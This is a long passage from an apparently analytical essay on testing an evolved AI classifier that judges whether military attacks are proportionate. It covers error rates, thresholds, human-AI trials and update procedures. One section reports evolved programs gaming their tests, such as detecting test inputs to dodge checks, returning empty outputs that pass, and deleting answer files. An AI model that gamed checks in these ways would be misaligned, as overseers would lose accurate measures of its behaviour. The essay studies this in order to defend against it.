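| False clearances | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| False alarms | 57 | 114 | 0 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 44% | 23% | no warnings |
| Accuracy | 93.8% | 87.1% | 95.0% |

Even with the better rates, fewer than half of the warnings are right. There are 19 proportionate attacks for every disproportionate one, so even a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct warnings. On the rule table itself, if 22 of the 54 states are disproportionate, a classifier with the same rates catches about 20 of them and raises about two false alarms, so 91% of its warnings are right. If a supplier quotes that figure, it would apply in practice only if about two attacks in five were disproportionate.

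Accuracy is misleading here, because the program that never warns gets the highest score. The ROC curve, a common graph, plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It doesn't show how rare disproportionate attacks are, and Salako and Muhammad warn that it can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. A precision–recall curve, which plots the share of warnings that are right against the detection rate, is more informative.

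A warning that is usually wrong can still be valuable. In the first column, a warning raises the chance that an attack is disproportionate from 5% to 44%, which is ample reason for a lawyer to review the attack. A clearance lowers the chance from 5% to about 0.6%, but only to 1.8% with the weaker rates.

The rarity of disproportionate attacks also means that more cases must be labelled for the test. A low overall error rate can hide many false clearances, so the tester needs a separate bound on how often the classifier clears disproportionate attacks. Only disproportionate cases count towards that bound. To show that the classifier clears fewer than 1% of them, the tester needs 299 disproportionate cases with no false clearances. If 50 in 1,000 proposed attacks are disproportionate, advisers would have to label about 5,980 to find that many.

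Writing disproportionate cases is much quicker, but people tend to write obvious ones, and the bound then applies only to those. Maathuis suggests testing the immune system on historical engagements. These would be more realistic, but records of attacks that took place leave out the plans that a legal adviser stopped, which are probably the best source of disproportionate cases. Testers should ask for the rejected plans as well.

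### Choosing a threshold

The evolved 54-bit policy returns only a label, so it has no threshold to adjust. Other classifiers estimate the probability q that an attack is disproportionate and flag the attack if q is high enough. Let C be the cost of a false clearance and A the cost of a false alarm. Clearing the attack has an expected cost of qC, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q)A. Flagging is better when

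q > A / (A + C).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false clearance is nine times as bad, it is 10%.

This works only if about one in ten attacks given a probability of 10% really is disproportionate. Because 22 of the 54 training states are disproportionate, the classifier's probabilities will be far too high where such attacks are rarer. If only one attack in 20 is disproportionate, and the mix of cases within each class is the same as in training, a stated 50% corresponds to about 7%. The correction multiplies the odds by (5/95) / (22/32). To flag attacks with a real probability above 10%, the tester would need a threshold of 59% on the uncorrected score.

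If nobody trusts the probabilities, the tester can compare settings by counting errors. The table below compares invented settings on the same 1,000 attacks. Each false alarm adds one penalty point, and the last three columns give the total penalty when each false clearance adds 1, 10 or 50 points.

| Setting | False clearances | False alarms | Cost at 1 | Cost at 10 | Cost at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
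| Few warnings | 15 | 19 | 34 | 169 | 769 |
| Moderate | 5 | 57 | 62 | 107 | 307 |
| Many warnings | 1 | 190 | 191 | 200 | 240 |

Choosing the setting with the highest accuracy weights both errors equally, as if an unlawful attack were no worse than an unnecessary review. The moderate setting is best when a false clearance is between 3.8 and 33 times as bad as a false alarm, and the cautious setting is best above that range. The people who commission the classifier therefore don't have to agree on an exact ratio. If one thinks it is 5 and another thinks it is 30, both should choose the moderate setting.

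Some people will refuse to weigh unlawful deaths against staff time. They can set a limit on false clearances, such as 2% of disproportionate attacks, and choose the setting that meets it with the fewest false alarms. Here that is the cautious setting, which wrongly clears one in 50 disproportionate attacks. It requires 190 reviews, or about 63 hours of a lawyer's time at 20 minutes each. If no lawyer in the unit has that much time, the setting will not work as intended.

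Whichever method they use, testers should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the error rates on another, because the threshold that does best out of many on a given set will have done so partly by chance.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

In the table, the number of required tests grows tenfold each time the permitted error rate falls tenfold. Two papers from 1993 applied this arithmetic to aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A system at that limit runs for an average of ten billion hours between failures, so waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000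 copies running at once.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't make the method work, because the common faults show up first and the remaining ones are rarer and rarer. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that in tests of a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also shows that when a system has run for some period without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge can give it only an even chance of lasting as long again.

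A proportionality classifier can meet a less strict standard than an airliner, but even that standard may be impractical to meet. With an error rate of 0.1%, a classifier that assessed the 1,000 or so targets of the first day of the Iran campaign would have given about one wrong verdict. Reducing that to one every ten days at the same pace requires an error rate of 0.01%, which takes 29,956 cases to demonstrate. At ten minutes a case, each adviser on the panel would need about 125 forty-hour weeks to assess them.

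Butler and Finelli concede that testing can establish very low failure rates for a system that rarely receives inputs in use but processes them quickly in a test. They calculate that a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to run each test needs only 16 days of testing. A proportionality classifier can process thousands of files a minute, but they add that somebody must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. For proportionality, checking the answers is nearly all of the work. If the classifier is a finite table, a complete check can show that it matches its rules, but the advisers' time still limits how well anyone can establish that its verdicts are right.

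Later writers have disputed how far the argument applies. Ashmore (2014), of the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability is measurable in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. If so, merely following a standard that omits such measurements may miss chances to reduce risk. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who had taken their earlier paper to set a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They added that cheap computing had since made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the reference answers were trustworthy.

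### Combining tests with other evidence

Testers usually know something about a system before the first test. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. A full prior requires far more detail than anyone can justify. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) started a line of work called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires less detail. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, considers every prior that fits the statement, and uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the system.

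Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that a classifier's error rate is at most 0.1%, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 1%. The most pessimistic prior puts the whole of θ at exactly 0.1% and everything else just above 1%, where a long run of successes is as likely as it can be for an unacceptable classifier. After n correct verdicts, the confidence is

θ × 0.999^n / (θ × 0.999^n + (1 − θ) × 0.99^n).

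| Confidence before testing that the error rate is at most 0.1% | Correct verdicts needed in a row |
|---|---|
| 25% | 447 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 75% | 204 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

The method greatly reduces the number of tests needed by an assessor who already has good reasons for confidence. An assessor who is evenly divided needs 326 tests, compared with 299 for the simple bound. The two kinds of 95% differ, since the method's is a degree of belief and the simple bound's limits how often a procedure goes wrong. In the last row, the prior is enough without any tests.

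Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, likewise find that prior knowledge could help substantially if a vehicle's design gives strong grounds to expect safety before it goes on the road. Machine learning tends to weaken those grounds. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes operational tests more important.

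A small evolved rule tree has an advantage over a large network because a tester can prove properties of it and a lawyer can read it. This evidence supports confidence that the program follows its rules. It is much weaker support for the claim that θ describes, that advisers would agree with 99.9% of the verdicts on real attacks. The developer's record is another possible source of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, starting from ignorance, n successes in n earlier projects give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed. Three successful classifiers would justify a probability of 80%, and a team with no field-proven proportionality classifier would get 50%.

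Errors during the test are a more serious problem for the conservative method. In the example above, a single error would permanently reduce the confidence to zero. The assessor never excluded the possibility that θ rests entirely on the classifier being perfect, and an error would rule out perfection, leaving only the unacceptable error rates. Confidence can recover from an error only if the assessor has grounds for saying at the outset that the rate is very low but not zero.

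The 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad extends this to classifiers that can fail in two ways. An assessor may be sure that the total error rate is above zero but still allow that the classifier might never make one particular kind of error. The first error of that kind then destroys all confidence. If the assessor can also set a minimum rate for each kind, confidence can recover, but in one of their examples this takes about 1,000 times as many further successes as it seems to take when the records show only that a failure occurred. The records of a proportionality classifier should therefore show whether each error was a false clearance or a false alarm. Otherwise, an assessor may wrongly believe that a few thousand more successes will make up for an error.

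A supplier could shorten a test by choosing a higher prior, since raising θ from 50% to 90% cuts the number of cases needed from 326 to 83. The tester should have someone independent of the supplier set θ and write down the reasons before anyone sees a result. If reasonable assessors might choose any value from 50% to 90%, the tester should plan for 326 cases.

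## Testing the classifier together with its users

Even a very accurate classifier can lead to bad decisions, because a commander can accept a wrong verdict or overrule a right one. Testers therefore also have to measure how officers and legal advisers decide when they see the classifier's verdict.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the system raised no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

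Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles helped cause two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

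In a trial of a proportionality classifier, people would show automation bias if they approved disproportionate attacks that the classifier had wrongly cleared but refused the same attacks without advice. They would show aversion if they approved such attacks despite a correct warning. Distrust can also help, since a commander who doubts a verdict of "proportionate" will look harder at the file. A general measure of trust can't separate these effects. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at two American war colleges about what shapes their trust in AI, but testers need to know how officers act on each verdict.

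### An accurate classifier that makes decisions worse

Suppose a legal adviser reviews 2,000 proposed attacks, of which 100 are disproportionate. Working alone, the adviser stops 90 of those 100 and also stops 190 of the 1,900 proportionate attacks. A classifier also flags 90 of the 100 disproportionate attacks, but wrongly flags only 38 of the proportionate ones. Its accuracy is 97.6%, compared with 90.0% for the adviser.

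The adviser then starts using the classifier. They are busy and its record reassures them, so they skim the files it has cleared and catch only two of its ten false clearances. They also dismiss 18 of its 90 correct warnings as oversensitive.

| | Disproportionate attacks stopped (of 100) | Disproportionate attacks approved | Proportionate attacks stopped (of 1,900) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
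| Adviser alone | 90 | 10 | 190 | 90.0% |
| Classifier alone | 90 | 10 | 38 | 97.6% |
| Adviser with classifier | 74 | 26 | 22 | 97.6% |

The adviser's accuracy rises from 90.0% to 97.6%, but the number of unlawful attacks that go ahead also rises, from 10 to 26. The accuracy gain comes entirely from fewer false alarms.

If the adviser's mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, an adviser working alone would have caught nine of the ten attacks that the classifier wrongly cleared and 81 of the 90 it flagged. Skimming therefore means that seven fewer attacks are caught, and dismissing warnings means nine fewer. Training people to distrust the classifier might recover some of the seven but lead them to dismiss more warnings.

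Changing the procedure could fix both problems. If the adviser judges every file before seeing the classifier's verdict, and the headquarters holds any attack that either the adviser or the classifier flags, it stops 99 of the 100 disproportionate attacks. It also holds about 224 proportionate attacks for further review, slightly more than the adviser stopped alone.

### What experiments have found

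Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task, identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They changed it 23% of the time. After AI advice, people with a moderate background in AI switched about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most.

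This study mainly measured switching, which counts a corrected mistake the same as a new one. Participants also got only 53% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to advice.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, a careful person could check the AI's advice against a guide. When the advice in these rounds was wrong, cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after statistical adjustment. The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

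Even the 8.3% understates how often wrong advice does damage, because it includes rounds in which the cadet had already made the same mistake. Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, and the matched public got 52%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally accurate, wrong advice led cadets to abandon a right answer in about 11% of the rounds where they had one, and the public in about 35%.

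The paper reports that algorithm aversion was equally common in both groups, at 44% to 45% of rounds, but this probably counts many people who had no objection to the advice. There were 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The paper analyses 516, so it seems to have kept the rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. In those rounds, a cadet who kept a right answer would count as having rejected correct advice. A trial of a proportionality classifier should avoid this by separately counting cases where the advice contradicts a person's first answer.

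Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. A supplier who tells users that a classifier is "100% accurate" may therefore lead them to accept more false clearances. The briefing in a trial should match the one users will get in service.

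In the largest military study cited here, AI advice made people more cautious. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when collateral damage was high. According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. More detailed information removed this difference, and the researchers found no automation bias.

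That is hard to reconcile with reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target in Gaza. *Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 article by Shoker and Dorsey on the international law blog Opinio Juris, cites those reports as evidence of extreme time pressure, but Kahn and colleagues think that early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. A reader of Schneier on Security suggested that people may also behave more carefully in an experiment than during a campaign. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study. The study's result also concerns recommendations to strike, and people who hesitate over those might still ignore a warning not to strike.

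*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian trial in which 81 trainee officers watched films of a person approaching friendly soldiers with either a weapon or a harmless object, and had to decide whether to shoot. Labels imitating image-recognition software were correct, wrong or absent. The labels had no statistically significant effect, even on the 27 trainees who saw blurred footage.

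Correct labels could have helped a lot in one set of films. With clear footage, military clothing and wrong labels, the statistical model estimates a 94% chance of a correct decision when the person held a rifle but only 32% when the person held an oddly shaped camera. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, offer this warning as one reason the trainees ignored the labels. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

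Advice had much more influence on a question of values. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked with a human or robot adviser for three months. They then faced an invented war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. Sacrificing all the civilians would lead to 4 million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the soldiers would lead to 6 million. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. When it then recommended minimising civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed again. Human and robot advisers had about the same influence. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again.

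Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, that AI advice strongly influenced people when the evidence was uncertain. Participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians, and they reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed at random.

These results fit the idea that people rely most on advice they can't easily check, although the experiments differ in too many ways to prove it. If the idea is true, proportionality is a risky subject for automated advice, because nothing an officer can see in the file settles whether harm is excessive. None of the experiments gave an officer a verdict on proportionality, so a tester has to run a new trial to measure how often officers accept such verdicts.

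### Designing the trial

The participants should be the officers and legal advisers who will use the classifier. The cases should be files on which an independent panel has agreed, so that each has a reference verdict. Suppose the tester recruits 60 people, divides them into three groups of 20, and picks nine disproportionate attacks in three sets of equal difficulty:

| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
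|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | No advice | Correct warning | False clearance |
| Group 2 | Correct warning | False clearance | No advice |
| Group 3 | False clearance | No advice | Correct warning |

Nobody judges the same attack twice, but each attack appears under all three conditions. So if people approve more attacks after a false clearance, it can't be because those attacks were harder to judge.

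Each participant also judges 36 proportionate attacks, nine without advice, 26 with a correct clearance and one with a false alarm. Four of the 33 verdicts each participant sees, or 12%, are therefore wrong. Wrong verdicts provide the most useful data, but if there were more of them, participants would soon learn to ignore the classifier and it would look safer than it is. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Even 12% may be too high, so a tester who can spread the trial over a week-long exercise should use a lower share.

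The wrong verdicts should be mistakes the classifier made in earlier tests of its rules and edge cases. Random wrong verdicts would include absurd ones that anybody would catch.

If 60 people each judge three falsely cleared attacks, the trial produces 180 judgements. Judgements by the same person tend to be similar, and if their correlation is 0.2, the 180 provide about as much information as 129 independent ones. If participants approve 40% of these attacks, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. That margin applies only to the nine attacks used in the trial, and a claim about attacks in general would need more cases.

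The time limit should match the intended use. A headquarters that handles 1,000 targets a day receives one every 86 seconds, so ten advisers working around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each. At four minutes a file, the 45 files take three hours. A second session with a much shorter limit would show how quickly decisions get worse as the pace rises.

The trial should show users the classifier's verdict at the same point as the software will in service, even if that is as soon as the file opens. In the aircraft experiments, participants answered before they saw any advice, which makes changes of mind easy to count but may also protect people from automation bias. A separate group can judge before seeing the verdict, to test whether this improves decisions.

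The tester then measures:

- **Accepted false clearances.** How many more disproportionate attacks do people approve after a false clearance than without advice?
- **Ignored warnings.** How many disproportionate attacks do they approve despite a correct warning?
- **Obeyed false alarms.** How many proportionate attacks do they stop because of a wrong warning?
- **Recorded reasons.** Does the written reason weigh the harm against the advantage, or only repeat the verdict?
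- **Reactions to "no verdict".** In a few extra files, do people look for the missing information, send the case to a lawyer, or go ahead?

The first two measures can be combined with the classifier's own detection rate. If it flags a share d of disproportionate attacks, and people approve a share w of those it flags and a share c of those it clears, then the share of disproportionate attacks that go ahead is

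d × w + (1 − d) × c.

Suppose people approve 25% of disproportionate attacks without advice, 10% after a correct warning and 40% after a false clearance. With a detection rate of 90%, the formula gives an approval rate of 13%, so the classifier roughly halves the number of unlawful approvals. If its detection rate were below 50%, it would increase them. In the earlier example the detection rate is also 90%, but the adviser approves 20% of the flagged attacks and 80% of those wrongly cleared, so the approval rate is 26%.

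Someone who doesn't know which advice each participant saw should grade the participants' reasons. Grading can be consistent, since two raters in the study by Tossell and colleagues coded 101 written explanations with a kappa of 0.87. Participants' confidence is a poor substitute for graded reasons, because the Australian trainees were overwhelmingly confident even in their wrong decisions. After the trial, the tester should tell participants which verdicts were deliberately wrong, so that they don't take false lessons back to their units.

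### A simulated human-AI assessment

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, used a computer model of a human and an AI that assess proportionality together. In their scenario, a cyberattack would switch off a coastal city's air-defence servers for an hour so that aircraft could get through, but it might also cut hospital data links and disrupt ship traffic control.

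The model follows six quantities through an hour of planning: the human's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared understanding of the situation, the human's trust in the AI, the AI's authority, and the human's workload. An equation determines how each one changes. For example, the AI's authority changes at a rate of

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty.

Trust starts at 0.40, shared understanding at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority at first grows at a rate of 0.18. For about half an hour, the human and the AI learn from each other, and a score comparing military advantage with expected harm stays slightly above zero. Trust then collapses, the AI loses its authority and the score turns negative. The score is positive for 44% of the hour, or about 26 minutes. Maathuis and Cools conclude from this that the planners should delay, abandon or revise the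 attack.

The starting values and weights are assumptions, and no people took part, so the 44% is not evidence about how people behave with a classifier. It also doesn't show whether such an attack would be lawful, because the law has no test based on the share of planning time during which a score is positive. In addition, the model makes military advantage depend partly on the AI's authority, so the attack's advantage falls when the human stops trusting the AI, even though the air defences are the same. Anyone with the code could check how much the 44% depends on each assumption by changing that assumption by 20%.

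The model is more useful for suggesting questions to test in a trial. For instance, a tester could introduce conflicting information halfway through a session and see whether users stop trusting the classifier as suddenly as the model predicts.

### Testing the whole workflow

A trial with individual advisers still leaves out much of a headquarters. Shoker and Dorsey argue that evaluation should cover the complete system, including the model, its data and interfaces, the people who operate it, the command structure and the pace of work. A model that does well on a fixed set of questions may do badly when staff must process thousands of outputs and judge each one in seconds. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that such systems can operate within the law, instead of waiting for evidence of harm.

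Their argument is persuasive for a proportionality classifier because each person in the chain may rely on someone else's check. An analyst may enter a rough estimate, believing the classifier will catch mistakes. The legal adviser may take the estimate as settled, and the commander may see only that both the classifier and the legal adviser approved. Before the Minab strike, some staff similarly expected their software to flag outdated information. To test the whole workflow, evaluators would plant an error in the intelligence and record who, if anyone, notices it.

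The number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. Suppose a headquarters judges 20 disproportionate proposals a month and wrongly approves 5% of them, which is one attack. With a classifier it wrongly approves only 2%, but the time saved lets it consider five times as many proposals. If the same share of proposals is disproportionate, it now approves two unlawful attacks a month. Shereshevsky argues that lawful attacks could increase too, because armed forces have often left lawful targets alone when they lacked the capacity to strike them all, and faster systems remove that limit. He presents this as a theoretical argument that still needs empirical study.

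Supporters expect AI to reduce civilian harm. According to Dobos and colleagues, they argue that soldiers make mistakes because they have little information and even less time, and that software could prevent some of these mistakes by quickly drawing attention to what matters. The US Department of Defense reports that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise.

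Shoker and Dorsey reply that nobody has independently verified the department's claim, and that faster validation is not necessarily more accurate. They also point to nearly 1,700 civilian deaths that the monitoring group Airwars documented in Iran during the first 40 days of the war, in which American forces used AI to help select targets. These deaths show that AI-supported targeting can accompany great civilian harm, but not whether the campaign would have killed more or fewer people without AI.

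An exercise can provide that comparison on a small scale. Several headquarters staffs, half with the classifier and half without, receive the same simulated intelligence for a week. The organisers then count the unlawful attacks each staff approves, the lawful ones it stops, and the civilians killed.

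## Testing again after the classifier is evolved further

The tests and trials described so far each examine one version of the classifier, but supporters of evolutionary methods want it to keep changing. Maathuis criticises earlier work for rarely including feedback loops, suggests that evolutionary methods could learn from after-action reviews, and hopes for "real-time adaptability in high-stakes battlefield environments". In a paper on SARSA and PPO, Maathuis also calls for systems that refine their judgements through experience. The published models all learned from fixed rules, so learning from experience is still only a proposal.

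Further evolution is appealing because a fixed classifier repeats its mistakes whenever the same situation comes up, but further evolution also replaces the program that the testers examined. At a mutation rate of 0.01 per bit, a copy of the 54-bit policy has a 42% chance of differing from its parent in at least one verdict, even without crossover. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) puts no limits on what a manufacturer may change in an update, and therefore treats each update as an entirely separate model.

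### Frozen, periodic and continuous learning

A frozen classifier does not change after testing. The test results remain valid while its inputs and use stay the same, but its error rate can still rise if the war changes.

With periodic updates, developers evolve a new version of the classifier away from operations, and users receive it only after testers have examined it. The classifier in use does not change between updates.

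With continuous learning, the classifier changes while it is in service. Sloss and Gustafson distinguish evolutionary algorithms that run for a fixed number of generations from continuous ones, which have no upper limit on generations. If the classifier changes every night, testing can't keep up. At ten minutes a case, the 299 cases needed to show an error rate below 1% would take each adviser about 50 hours, and by then users would have a different version. Two headquarters that started with the same program might soon get different verdicts on the same attack.

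A safer way to learn from operations is to let a copy evolve in the background while the frozen version advises users. The copy receives the same files, and the system records its verdicts without showing them to anyone. Testers can then examine the copy as a candidate for the next periodic update.

Periodic testing can still miss a slow decline if testers compare each version only with the one before it. Feng and colleagues call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. In one of their simulations, an update is acceptable if it improves either the detection rate or the share of negative cases correctly cleared, and worsens neither by more than 5 percentage points. Each proposed update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the measure that falls alternates, so every two updates lower both by 1.25 points. Ten such updates, each acceptable under this rule, would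 lower a detection rate of 90% to 83.75%.

In the simulation, requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version controlled the decline. Comparing updates only with the first version worked badly when good and bad proposals alternated, since an update can be better than the first version but worse than the current one. Even the better policies rely on stable conditions. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, which is unlikely in a war.

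### The attacks that produce no feedback

After-action reports cover only attacks that took place. This is an example of the selective-labels problem, which *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes as having to evaluate a new system on data collected under the decision system it is meant to improve.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 proposed attacks, in which a classifier flags 45 of the 50 disproportionate attacks and 57 of the 950 proportionate ones. Suppose the commander follows every verdict, so that the 898 attacks that go ahead include the five false clearances. Reviewers then label all 898 correctly, and the developer uses those labels to score three programs:

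| Program | Correct on the 898 reviewed attacks | False clearances among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Current classifier | 893 (99.4%) | 5 |
| Always "proportionate" | 893 (99.4%) | 50 |
| Flags the five known mistakes and clears everything else | 898 (100%) | 45 |

The reviewed attacks are exactly the ones the current classifier cleared, so it gets the same score as a program that never warns. The program with the perfect score clears nine times as many disproportionate attacks as the current classifier.

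In the 54-bit policy, verdicts that get no feedback also drift at random. Suppose the policy starts by matching the invented rule, which has 19 disproportionate states. If commanders refuse every attack in those states, the 19 bits for them stop affecting the score. When every copy can mutate, the chance that a given unscored bit has the opposite value after g generations is (1 − 0.98^g)/2. After 100 generations on one batch of reports, this is 43%, so the verdicts for about eight of the 19 states would have changed to clearances without lowering the score.

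The remedy is for advisers to judge the refused attacks from their files as well. In the example, judging all 102 takes each adviser 17 hours.

### Why results teach the wrong standard

Even complete records of results would be a poor training signal. Suppose an attack on a lone sentry has a 10% chance of killing 30 civilians in the next building, and no reasonable commander would order it. If forces carry out 100 such attacks, about 90 will kill no civilians. A fitness function that labels attacks by their results would then give about 90 points to a classifier that approves them all and 10 to one that rejects them all. The search would therefore favour approving these reckless attacks, and would do so more strongly if they killed civilians less often.

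Military advantage has the same problem. If an enemy commander leaves a building an hour before a strike, the strike gains nothing, but the advantage the attacker reasonably anticipated still counts. Using reviewers' verdicts instead of raw results helps only if the reviewers don't know the results, because knowing the outcome biases people's judgment.

Strike results help correct estimates of harm. Suppose staff expected 40 civilian deaths from 100 strikes and investigators counted 90. If the estimates were too low, a reasonable commander should expect more deaths from similar strikes. The developer should then correct the method that estimates deaths, not the rule for weighing them.

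### Programs that exploit their score

A genetic algorithm favours whatever raises the score, including solutions its designers would reject. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects examples of this from more than 50 researchers. In one, researchers used GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, to fix a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. Their tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed.

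In another case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. Ofria's system tested every mutant in isolation and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms survived by evolving to stop replicating when they received the test inputs. When Ofria made the inputs resemble normal ones, the organisms evolved to perform only sometimes the tasks that sped up replication, so some of them passed. The problem ended only when Ofria tracked replication rates along each lineage and removed organisms that would have outpaced their ancestors.

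Several of these cases suggest precautions for a proportionality classifier:

| What the evolved programs did | Precaution |
|---|---|
| Returned an empty list, which counted as sorted | Penalise "no verdict" on files that contain everything needed |
| Deleted the files that held the right answers, which gave every candidate a perfect score | Keep the expected verdicts where the classifier has no access to them |
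| Ignored what the food was and ate every second item, because food and poison alternated | Shuffle the test cases |
| Stopped replicating when they received the test inputs | Make test files look like live ones, and monitor verdicts in service |
| Produced a braking force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero | Test extremely high harm figures |

Evolved programs with more freedom might be able to delete files, which a string of 54 verdicts can't do. But even a simple policy can exploit a badly chosen score. For example, if a fitness function deducts points for reported civilian deaths, a policy can score well by approving attacks in places where deaths go unreported.

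### Why a test suite wears out

A classifier can also come to fit a test suite just because developers keep using the suite to choose between versions. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this adaptive overfitting and explains that a test set is no longer a true test set once information about it has reached the developer.

A classifier with an error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 cases with no errors allowed. If a developer submits 20 such classifiers that make unrelated errors, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, each classifier must have only a 0.25% chance of passing, which requires a test of 597 cases with no errors allowed.

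That figure assumes that the developer fixed all 20 versions in advance. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, consider a developer who chooses each version after learning whether the earlier ones passed. For 20 tests, the possible sequences of results form a tree of 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 versions. The simplest correction divides the 5% among all of them, so each test needs 1,678 cases with no errors. Feng and colleagues developed less wasteful corrections. In their experiments, these still controlled wrong approvals and approved substantially more good updates.

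The calculation also assumes that the developer learns only "pass" or "fail". If testers reveal which cases a version got wrong, the developer can fix those cases and leave similar ones wrong. But developers need examples of mistakes to make repairs, so testers can keep two collections. They use an open regression suite of known mistakes to check that those mistakes don't return, and a sealed set to estimate the error rate. When testers reveal a case from the sealed set, they move it to the regression suite and replace it with a fresh one.

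Testers should decide in advance how many times they will use a sealed set. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) explains that the set's statistical power shrinks with each reuse. Replacing all 299 cases for each of four updates a year would take each adviser about 200 hours a year, which is a good reason to update less often.

### An update procedure

1. **Record the version.** Save the classifier, fitness function, training labels, rule table and the numerical range for each input level. Attach the version number to every verdict, so that investigators can later find out which version gave it.
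2. **Run the regression suite.** Include the order check, the edge cases and every mistake found in service. If the classifier has a complete rule table, compare every state again.
3. **List the changed verdicts.** Run the old and new versions on the same files, including refused attacks.
4. **Review every new clearance.** Advisers judge each attack that the old version flagged or declined to judge and the new one clears, without seeing either verdict.
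5. **Run the sealed test.** Tell the developer only whether the new version passed.
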